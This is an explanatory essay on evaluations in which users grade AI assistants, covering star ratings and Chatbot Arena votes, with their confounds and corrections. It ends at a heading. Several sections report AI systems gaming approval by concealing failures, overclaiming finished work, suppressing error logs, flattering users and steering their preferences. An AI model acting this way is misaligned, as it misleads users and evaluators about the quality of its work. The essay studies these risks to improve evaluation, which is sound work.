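# When the person an AI helps also grades it: user-judged evaluations, their confounds and their alternatives

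## What roles does one person play in these evaluations?

A user-judged evaluation is a test of an AI assistant in which the person who received the help also decides how good it was. Examples include the five-star prompt at the end of a chat and the arena, a public site where visitors type a request, compare responses from anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site then ranks the models by these votes. Both kinds of score are easy to collect in large numbers, and they come from the people the assistants are meant to help. But it is hard to tell what the scores measure, because one person has several roles at once.

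Suppose a woman in the United States works from her spare room and asks an AI assistant whether she can deduct the cost of the room on her federal tax return. Employees generally cannot claim this deduction, though self-employed people can. She is an employee, but she doesn't mention it and the assistant doesn't ask. The assistant tells her she can, sets out the calculation in clear steps and compliments her on thinking of it, and she gives the conversation five stars.

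She filled four roles in that exchange: the *informant*, who supplies the facts; the *task-setter*, who decides what to ask; the *recipient*, who gets the help; and the *judge*, who scores it. She did not know that her employment status mattered when she typed the question, and she could not have learned this from the answer before she rated it. An accountant who had seen her payslip would have scored the same answer very differently.

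Her five stars are *approval*, which covers anything a user expresses about the help, such as a vote, a thumbs-up, a satisfaction score or a word of praise. A *measured outcome* is a result that someone establishes without asking the user, such as whether the tax authority allows the deduction. Two things besides the quality of the advice may have raised her approval. The confident, orderly explanation strengthened her belief that the answer was right, which is *persuasion* whether or not the answer is right. The compliment made the exchange more pleasant without improving the advice, which is *pleasing*. Neither term implies that the model intended the effect. *Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when independent judgment would serve the user better, is a common source of pleasing.

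### Confounds, and what a score measures

Persuading and pleasing the user are confounds here. A confound is something that affects the score but isn't what the evaluation is meant to measure, so we can't tell from the score alone which of the two affected it. We would expect a user to give five stars to good advice, but also to bad advice delivered well.

Tests with answer keys have confounds too. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1 percent require a specific output format, which can be hard for a model to produce. A model that solves a mathematics problem but gets the format wrong loses the mark, so the score also measures formatting. They suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries. The equivalent for a star rating would be to measure how much tone alone changes the rating.

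The general name for the issue is construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. In social science, a *construct* is a quantity, such as intelligence or helpfulness, that nobody can measure directly the way they measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. A score should correlate with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and correlate less with measures of different constructs (discriminant validity). A rating labelled "quality of tax advice" should rise when more people file correct returns, and should not change when only the warmth of the answers changes.

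Usability research gave reason to doubt this kind of agreement long before chatbots. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) starts from a meta-analysis by Hornbæk and Law, who pooled usability studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 among users' satisfaction, success and speed. Two measures that correlate at 0.2 share about 4 percent of their variance. That average covers many kinds of study and shouldn't be applied directly to AI assistants, but it does mean that we can't assume satisfied users are successful ones.

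A weak correlation doesn't necessarily count against the rating, either. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) separates who judges (the user or a third party) from what they judge (quality or preference). For example, a reader can think a story is good and still dislike that kind of story. If the company running the tax assistant calls its stars "satisfaction", the woman's rating is a valid record of her satisfaction, but it becomes misleading when someone reads it as a score for the advice.

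### Who holds each role

Evaluators can divide the four roles in many ways. These are five common designs.

| Design | Informant | Task-setter | Recipient | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style benchmark | Benchmark's authors | Benchmark's authors | Nobody | Program with an answer key |
| Live product rating | User | User | User | User |
| Arena | User | User | User | User, comparing two responses |
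| Simulated-user benchmark | Benchmark's authors, through a model that plays the user | Benchmark's authors | The model that plays the user | A program or a model, sometimes the one that played the user |
| Trial with an independently measured outcome | Usually the researchers | Usually the researchers | Participant | Answer key, test or clock |

The exam-style design dominates published research. In the sample that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3 percent of benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match with a key, and 13 percent used human ratings of any kind. The arena row is much like one column of a table in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch post by LMSYS, the research group that founded the site. That column gives "User prompts" as the source of the questions and "User" as the evaluator. The next column describes an earlier test in which the model GPT-4 filled both roles,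 writing the questions and judging the answers.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes τ-bench, a typical simulated-user benchmark that tests customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, following a written instruction about what the customer wants, and a program checks whether the airline's or shop's database ends up in the right state. The crossword study by Lee and colleagues is a good example of a trial with a measured outcome. Participants solved puzzles with a language model's help. The researchers scored the accuracy of the solutions and separately recorded how helpful participants said the model had been.

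### From PARADISE to Chatbot Arena

Evaluations built around user satisfaction are older than language models. In 1997, *PARADISE*, by Walker, Litman and colleagues, proposed such a framework for spoken dialogue systems, such as the telephone agents that read out train times. Evaluators then commonly compared a system's replies with a key of reference answers, but a key assumes there is only one way to conduct the conversation. One timetable agent might confirm every city before moving on, while another includes its guess at the city in the next question. An earlier comparison of two such agents had found that the careful one was more successful but its dialogues were about twice as long, and nobody could say which difference mattered more.

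PARADISE settled the trade-off by asking users. The experimenters write a scenario, say an evening train from Torino to Milano, along with a key of the correct cities and times. After the call they check which values the caller and the system actually exchanged, and compute task success as

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the share of values that match the key and P(E) the share one would expect to match by chance. They also record costs, such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding, and the callers fill in a satisfaction survey. Linear regression then finds the weights with which success and costs best predict satisfaction:

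Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Each cᵢ is a cost, α and the wᵢ are the weights, and N expresses each quantity in standard deviations from its mean, so the weights are comparable.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for sixteen callers. Agent A had the higher average success (κ of 0.83 against 0.66), but its callers had an average of 27 repair utterances, against about 10 for Agent B, and rated it 2, against 3.5 for Agent B. The regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. Agent B scored higher overall, though the difference fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Invented data aren't evidence about real people, but they show that when satisfaction sets the weights, an agent that gets more journeys wrong can score higher if its callers mind less.

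The callers in this design did not hold all four roles, since the experimenters set the tasks and kept the key, but the callers' satisfaction was still the target of the whole calculation. In their 2006 critique, *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, Hajdinjak and Mihelič describe the framework as treating the maximizing of user satisfaction as a system's primary objective. They reprint its eight-question survey, which covers matters such as the pace of the conversation and whether the caller would use the system regularly. None of the questions is about whether the information was correct. They also relay Hone and Graham's objection that adding up the answers makes sense only if all the questions measure the same construct.

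In *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues first applied the method to real rather than invented data. They tested a telephone email reader and a train-schedule agent, and asked callers whether they thought they had completed the task. For both systems, that belief helped predict satisfaction, and measured success (κ) dropped out of the equation used to predict it. Their explanation for the email reader is that callers' perceptions of success sometimes differed from κ.

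A similar pattern has appeared with a language model. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) had programmers use GitHub's Copilot assistant to judge whether a medical-records system met privacy requirements. The programmers agreed with its assessments 91 to 94 percent of the time. Measured against two experts' verdicts, its F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) were 0.38 for how well each requirement was met and 0.20 for where in the code to look. In one case it cited the code for resetting passwords as evidence of a procedure for creating them, and the participant strongly agreed. When the researchers fitted the PARADISE equation, shorter responses and more initiative from the assistant were associated with higher satisfaction, while task success was the last factor dropped from the model. The model used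 32 dialogues and could easily have missed a moderate effect of task success, so the gap between agreement and accuracy is the more reliable finding.

Social chatbots had no key to be graded against. Amazon launched the Alexa Prize in 2016, a university competition to build "socialbots" with no purpose beyond good conversation. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) gives the competition's target as a coherent, engaging 20-minute chat that earns at least 4 out of 5. When a chat ended, the device asked how the user felt about "speaking with this socialbot again". Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) note in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* that the rater was the person who had held the conversation, whereas most earlier work on conversation without a task had used separate raters afterwards.

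These ratings decided the finalists in 2018, according to *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018). *Conversational AI* (2018) reports that teams that worked on the science and put little emphasis on the conversational experience did not rank highest with users. That may well be the right result for small talk. But the ratings were sensitive to how Amazon asked for them. Users in general gave an average of 3, while volunteers Amazon had recruited to rate engagement averaged 2.4. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that closer scrutiny lowers the score, although the two groups were also made up of different people.

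Chatbot Arena extended the arrangement from small talk to anything a person might ask a language model. It opened in spring 2023 and had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by the following January (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the pairwise wins and losses into one rating for each language model. On their slide for the 2024 ICML conference, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". In the slide's example, a user reads two answers, notices that one rests on a wrong interpretation, and votes for the other. The woman with the spare room could not have done that, because two answers to her question could both have missed the fact she left out.

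### Why these designs spread

User verdicts are attractive mainly because they need no answer key. LMSYS observed that people bring assistants open-ended problems and that it is very hard to write a program to grade the responses. Chiang and colleagues add that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is sometimes unattainable. Grading is even harder outside the laboratory, where the user is the obvious judge. Walker and colleagues had already noted that success is an objective measure only when the task is well defined, as in a controlled experiment, and that in the field someone usually has to make a subjective judgment.

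Users also bring fresh tasks. Questions in a fixed test can leak into training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. LMArena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reports that about 70 percent of each month's prompts are new and concludes that no model can prepare for them. That is a fair point about the questions, but LMArena also says that developers who test there learn voters' tastes, including which phrasing sounds more helpful and what tone feels more human.

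The goals are also real, whereas fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Users also care about things that answer keys omit. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) collected 776 user evaluations of seven models and compared them with benchmark scores. The comparison pointed to a possible mismatch, in which benchmarks test correctness while users prioritize the experience of the conversation. Interest in asking the original user has therefore revived. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) asks the original user about single turns of a conversation, and contrasts this approach with several methods from 2020 to 2023 that estimated satisfaction without direct feedback from the users themselves.

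User judgments are a cheap form of human judgment, since the arena pays its voters nothing and gives them free access to the models instead. They are still no cheaper than a program that checks answers against a key, and Chiang and colleagues concede that low cost is part of why fixed tests remain the most common kind of evaluation. LMArena says its approach also improves quality, because people vote out of genuine interest and experts whom no labelling firm could hire assess answers to their own prompts. An expert asking about her own field is probably a better judge than a hired stranger, but the site also counts the votes of people who asked because they did not know the answer.

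## Why can a high rating come without good help?

Someone who asks a question because she doesn't know the answer can't check the reply against a known answer. Bad help can get a good rating from her through three channels. In the *information* channel, she misses any error that she couldn't detect from what she already knew or what the assistant told her. In the *task* channel, her requests, and sometimes her goals, shift towards what the assistant does well. In the *judgment* channel, agreement, confidence and polish raise the score directly. The spare-room example involved the information and judgment channels.

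### Failures the user doesn't see

Suppose assistant A solves 70 percent of its tasks and admits that it failed the rest. Assistant B solves 60 percent and presents its failures as finished work, and users catch one in four of those failures. Users approve everything except the failures they know about. Out of 100 tasks, A gets 70 approvals, while B gets 90, which include 60 for the tasks it solved and 30 for the failures nobody noticed.

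If users catch a share d of B's failures, B's score is

60 + 40 × (1 − d)

which comes down to A's 70 when d = 0.75. B keeps its lead until users catch three failures in four. With users catching only one in four, an assistant that solved nothing at all would score 75 percent and still beat A, although real users would presumably become suspicious well before that. A could also go from 70 to 92.5 percent by hiding its own failures, without solving one more task. Overclaiming by software agents, such as reporting a successful test that never ran, is the practical version of what B does.

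The example's assumptions work against A. An admission earns no credit in it, though many people would rather hear that a job failed than find out later. If users approved two out of three admissions, A would also score 90. Users might also punish a concealed failure more than an ordinary one. If each concealed failure they discovered cancelled two approvals, B's score would drop to 70. A thumbs-up button can't record that penalty, though the user may stop using the product.

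Economists call services like B's *credence goods*, a term Darby and Karni introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) for goods whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts these with search goods such as clothes, which people can inspect before buying, and experience goods such as wine, which people can judge once they drink it. A driver whose car runs again after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed the new part. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that the customer's worry continues after the repair is done and the bill is paid. A rating after use is a sensible way to judge wine, but customers who rate tax advice may not yet be able to judge it, and may never be.

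*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) sets out a standard model of such a market. Half the customers have a big problem and half have a small one, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the customer. If customers can't see which treatment they received and have no recourse when it fails, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Competition then pushes the price down to 3. Customers still come, because the treatment works half the time and so is worth 5 on average. After paying 3 they are left with 2, which is more than the 1.6 they would get by staying away. In this model, experts therefore keep all their customers without ever solving a big problem.

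The prediction assumes selfish experts who meet each customer once and have no reputation to protect. The human experts in Erlei's experiments were more honest than predicted. An AI assistant also has no bill to inflate, so the model applies only to the extent that approval replaces profit as the incentive, for example because a company picks the version that users rate highest.

### A proof about what the user can't see

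In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model hidden failures mathematically. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they choose, but the same quantities also describe an evaluation. Each run of an agent has a true value, G. The user sees only part of the run, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and assigns the run the value she expects given that belief, G_obs. The averages of G and G_obs over many runs are J and J_obs. With unlimited data, RLHF selects the agent with the highest J_obs, and a leaderboard of user scores would also rank agents by J_obs.

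For each run, Lang and colleagues define two errors:

Overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

Underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

They then compare an agent with a reference agent. An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is larger than the reference agent's and its apparent value is higher. B does this relative to A, since users overestimate B by 30 points on average and don't overestimate A. An agent shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is smaller but its true value is lower, meaning it gave up something useful to make its work look as good as it was. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser is better informed but the meeting is less useful.

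Their main theorem compares two agents. One has the highest possible apparent value but not the highest true value, and the other has the highest true value but not the highest apparent value. Relative to the second agent, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any agent,

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

The first agent has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so the left side of the equation is larger for the first agent. The right side must be larger too, so the first agent must have a higher average E⁺, a lower average E⁻, or both.

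In one of their examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that depends on them. Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA is worth another 10, but a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which makes a failure worse by a further amount r. If r = 5 and the agent installs the drivers, fails at CUDA and logs the error, the user sees a run worth −4. If it suppresses the error, the run is worth −9, but the log shows only the drivers, so the user can't tell it from a run worth 1 in which the agent stopped there. A user who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a hidden failure values this log at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−9) = −2. This is higher than −4, so the agent scores better by hiding the failure. Hiding it gives a better score whenever the user puts the chance of a hidden failure below 5/(5 + r), which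 is 50 percent here.

A more suspicious user stops the agent from hiding errors but can cause the other problem, overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully less than a third of the time, so the best choice is to install only the drivers. The suspicious user takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so the agent scores higher by attempting a CUDA installation that will probably fail and logging the error. Telling users to be more sceptical therefore isn't enough, because honest agents that work quietly will also lose points.

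The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It also assumes that people choose according to expected value, with some noise. Lang and colleagues admit that this second assumption is unrealistic but consider it an optimistic simplification. In their model, the user's view depends only on the state of the world, but a chat assistant usually also describes its own work, which gives it more ways to mislead.

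The gap between apparent and true value disappears if the user sees everything that matters, or if she knows exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasons perfectly from that. A user who knew B's record would value each apparently finished task at two-thirds, because only 60 of every 90 such tasks are solved, and B's average would fall to its true 60 percent. Few users have that knowledge, but published results from independent tests would give them some of it.

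Correcting the scores afterwards is harder. When Lang and colleagues built the user's limited view into the learning procedure, it found the best behaviour in three of four small simulations. This can't always work. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the user's choices contain no information about how much she minds the suppression. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points to a related mismatch, in which the program that learns from people's choices reads the whole run but the people saw only part of it. Treating a vote on the visible reply as a score for everything the agent did is the same mistake.

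### Requests and goals that move

Users learn what an assistant is good at and stop asking for help with other things. Suppose a man brings an assistant 50 emails to write and 50 spreadsheets to fix. It does well on 90 percent of the emails and 30 percent of the spreadsheets, so 60 of the 100 results are good. The next month he brings 50 emails but only 10 spreadsheets, because he has stopped asking for help with the others. Now 48 of the 60 results are good, and the success rate is 80 percent, though the assistant is only as capable as before. If he can recognise good work, his ratings will rise too.

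The higher number correctly describes how well the assistant serves him now, but it misleads a company that reads it as progress and a new customer who mostly needs spreadsheets. Live product ratings have the same problem across users, since people who got nothing useful may leave and stop rating. A benchmark with fixed tasks avoids this problem.

A user's goal can also change during a conversation. Suppose someone asks for a plan to clear her debts within a year, gets an attractive template for recording her spending, and ends up refining its colours and categories. When she rates the conversation, she may be judging the template rather than whether she got a plan. But she may also have discovered that a record of her spending was what she needed.

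*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an AI system can change the standard by which a person judges it. Models of an AI's decisions usually have a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each action. In this paper's model, the rule depends on the person's cognitive state, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can change.

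Their simplest example is Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now would score this at −100. The first item turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each further item at +100. If Bob scores each item as the system shows it, the system's total is −100 after one item, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by converting him. If Bob gives his scores only at the end, one item is enough, because he is already a conspiracy theorist when he scores it.

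A star rating at the end of a chat is a score of this second kind. Carroll and colleagues make the same comparison with RLHF, where people judge a response after reading it, and suggest that flattery, an authoritative manner or hidden information could help a response win. Bob's case differs from the hidden CUDA error because he knows exactly what the system showed him, and more information wouldn't change his rating.

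A more general theorem covers cases with two reward functions and a predictable, irreversible switch from one to the other. If the system can get a higher long-run average score after the switch than it ever could without it, then maximizing the person's moment-by-moment scores will favour causing the switch, provided the system plans far enough ahead. Planning only a short way ahead is also unsafe. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets the next click, even though it reduces trust later.

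Scoring everything by the person's original preferences would protect Bob, but a therapy chatbot scored this way might keep encouraging a client's unhealthy patterns of thought after he had begun to question them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each could either encourage undesirable influence or be so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice.

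The formal model of Bob's conversion also fits good teaching. A student might dread a statistics course and be grateful for it afterwards. We would usually trust her final rating over her first impression because it is better informed. The model doesn't distinguish her from Bob, so an evaluator needs an independent view about which kinds of influence are legitimate. This question doesn't arise when every version of the person would want the same thing, such as a ticket for the right train.

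Carroll and colleagues assume that we know all the person's possible reward functions, how they change, and what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Relaxing these assumptions would make the choice of objective harder. Their examples show that such failures can occur, but not how often real assistants change people's goals.

### Agreement, confidence and polish

The most direct way to raise a score is to change how the user feels about the reply. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied how Reddit users deal with legal advice from AI and found that people acted on it because it looked like a lawyer's work and reassured them. Professional form is a reasonable clue to competence, but it is less reliable than it used to be. Writing a well-organised legal letter once took training, and now a language model can produce one for any argument.

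Agreement can raise a score even with a judge who is immune to flattery. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed how this can happen between a worker and a supervisor. As the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model, a boss wants to estimate some number and has a rough guess. An employee can get a better estimate, and the harder he works, the better it will be. The boss can't observe the effort directly and nobody will ever find out the true number, so the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own guess. This makes some sense, because a careful estimate will usually be closer to that guess than a careless one.

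But if the employee knows that the boss thinks the number is 40, and his own work points to 60, he earns more by reporting something nearer 40, even if the boss isn't vain. The boss then loses part of the information the work was meant to provide. Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up incentive pay so that their workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (2000), replied that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and truthful reports, though a thumbs-up button is much less sophisticated than their contracts.

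Users often tell an assistant their guess without meaning to. Someone who types "I can deduct my spare room, can't I?" has revealed her guess, as the boss did. If she asks which rules apply to home offices without giving her own opinion, the assistant has less to agree with. Similarly, in Prendergast's setting, an employee who doesn't know the boss's guess has little reason to shade his report, because his own estimate is his best prediction of the boss's. The incentive to shade it also goes away if the true number eventually comes out and the boss can base pay on it.

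A mostly well-meaning adviser can have the same bias. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker about several projects and shares her preferences, except that he ignores what she would gain by choosing none of them. When choosing none is moderately attractive to her, he favours projects that look better, even if a different one would be better for both him and her. An assistant whose success depends on the user accepting a suggestion could likewise favour a familiar remedy over a better one that takes more explaining.

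### When users can check the work

Hidden failures stop raising ratings when checking is easy enough. A user can run a short program and see whether it gives the right output, or compare a train time with the railway's website. In the example of A and B, hiding failures stops helping B once users catch three in four of them. Many users seem to check far too little for that. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an industry survey, the EY AI Sentiment Index, in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified what AI produced. If a third of B's users checked everything and caught every failure, and nobody else caught any, B would still score about 87 percent. This is a rough estimate, because some failures come to light without a check and people probably check more when more is at stake.

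How users check advice also matters. Owens and colleagues found that a minority of users compared legal advice from several models, and that some, before acting, posted the advice for other Reddit users to assess. Comparing models will catch an error that only one makes, but not one that they share.

Waiting can let users judge help that they couldn't judge when they received it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 people who shopped with a chatbot's help. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn the products' features only by asking. Half used a model trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings that took simulated outcomes into account. Participants rated the conversation right after deciding and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. The researchers also scored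 each decision, from −1 for buying a product without the required feature, through 0 for buying nothing, to 1 for buying the cheapest product that had it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
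| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The participants' first ratings did not distinguish the two models, but their second ratings separated them by about a point. The participants were equally able judges both times, but they didn't know the outcome when they gave the first rating. The researchers could easily tell them within minutes, since one fact settled whether the purchase was a good one. Advice about a career or a medical treatment may take years to prove right or wrong, and by then many other things will have affected the result.

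Showing users what the assistant did may help less than showing them how it turned out. In Erlei's experiments with human experts and customers, requiring experts to solve the customer's problem made the market more efficient, but letting customers verify which treatment they had received did not. When the experts were language models with data from earlier human markets, verification attracted more customers, and the models then gave many of them too little treatment. A customer who can see that she got the cheap treatment still doesn't know whether she needed the expensive one. Similarly, someone who doesn't know the tax rules couldn't tell from a full record of a tax assistant's steps whether they were the right ones.

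User reports can still be useful under the right conditions. Bester and Dahm (2014), in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, study a market in which payment can depend only on the customer's report. If a cheap treatment fails, the customer gets the expensive one later. They show that contracts can achieve the best possible result if the delay causes no loss, or if one expert makes the diagnosis and another provides the treatment. Erlei also cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings improved outcomes in a market for expert services, while giving customers the means to diagnose the problem themselves did not.

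## What do votes in public chatbot arenas measure?

Voters in an arena choose which of two answers they prefer, without having to decide how good either one is. The best-known arena is Chatbot Arena, whose operator, LMArena, is now called Arena. Since July 2026, Arena has published fact-checks of a large sample of the answers, so we can compare voters' preferences with the answers' accuracy.

### From votes to ratings

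A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it. The answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both before choosing a winner, declaring a tie or pressing a button marked "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues asked visitors to compare answers rather than score them because they couldn't expect so many different people to apply one scale consistently.

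Hiding the models' names prevents voters from favoring a model for its reputation, but each voter also wrote the prompt and may not know the right answer.

To calculate the Bradley-Terry ratings, Arena chooses the values of R, one for each language model, that best fit all the votes under this formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A's rating is 30 points higher than B's, the exponent is −0.075, and A's chance of winning a decisive vote is 1/(1 + 10^−0.075), or about 54 percent. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so it can also predict results for models that have never been compared. If B is rated 30 points above C, then A is 60 points above C and should beat it about 59 percent of the time.

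It takes roughly 540 decisive votes between two models to distinguish a 54 percent win rate from an even split with the usual 95 percent confidence. A busy site can collect that many, but extra votes only give a more precise estimate of what voters prefer.

A model can get a high rating without voters finding its answers acceptable, because it only has to be the better of two. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024, when most votes were cast.

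Harder prompts don't seem to explain the change, since it remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty. Voters they tracked by network address became harsher over time, and later arrivals were harsher from their first recorded vote. Most likely, people got used to better models. A typical model from August 2024 would have scored about 78 percent against one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers in about a fifth of battles in each of those months. Arena votes are therefore much better evidence of which of two models people prefer than of whether either is good enough.

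### What voters notice

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley judge a sample of battles that users had already voted on, each between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73 to 83 percent of the time and with each other 79 to 90 percent of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of that gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

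The voters also underrated the stronger model. They preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81 percent of battles, while the two students preferred it in 87 and 89 percent. That is a lead of about 250 rating points by the voters' judgments and 330 to 370 by the students'. Both groups still ranked GPT-4-Turbo first, but it was far ahead of its opponents. Voters' oversights could matter more among today's leading models, which are much closer together.

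Experts and voters agreed less often in Search Arena, a section of the site for models that search the web. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to judge 100 battles. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the voters 68 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Miroyan and colleagues consider it essential that the person who wrote the prompt casts the vote, because nobody else knows what she wanted, and they don't treat the experts' choices as the correct ones.

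We can't tell from disagreement alone whether a ranking is wrong. Suppose careful judges would prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, but a quarter of voters click at random. A then wins 57.5 percent of the votes and stays ahead, though its Elo lead falls from 70 points to about 53. Mistakes that many voters share are more harmful, because they can put the worse model first.

Citations may lead many voters to make the same mistake. Miroyan and colleagues found that answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. They added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to the Bradley-Terry model. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting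 ones. Contradicting citations had no clear effect. These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. Still, the first two coefficients would probably have differed more if voters had opened the links.

Wu and Aji tested this more directly in *Style Over Substance* by giving crowd workers, experts and language models answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

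The harshest criticism of the arena comes from Surge AI, which sells human evaluation data and so competes with it. Surge AI examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. It doesn't explain how it selected the votes or who judged them, so the figure is hard to interpret. In one example that is easier to assess, a voter chose an answer which claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area, as the losing answer recognised. The voter could have checked this with a little geometry, but people often use an assistant to avoid working such things out themselves.

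### Correcting for style

Arena's first response to such problems was to adjust the ratings for presentation. An ordinary arena rating comes from a logistic regression, which predicts each vote from the identities of the two models. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four differences between the two answers: their length and their numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The formula becomes

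P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each β is a model's strength, each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a probability. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' token counts (tokens are words or parts of words) divided by their sum. The same 20-token difference therefore gives a larger z when the answers are short. It is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, and 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

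With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had the largest effect. Arena later added controls for emojis and tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them.

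Style control can't separate style that makes an answer clearer from style that only makes it look better. Suppose one model adds 300 words to show the steps of a calculation, and another adds 300 words of repetition. If longer answers generally win more votes, style control deducts the same amount from both. Li and colleagues similarly note that reasoning through a problem step by step may make an answer both longer and better. Style control also doesn't correct for false statements in short, plain answers. Separating these effects would take an experiment that presents the same content in different styles, and Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomized trials.

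The right correction may also depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its search rankings because style had different effects there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### Choosing a model to win votes

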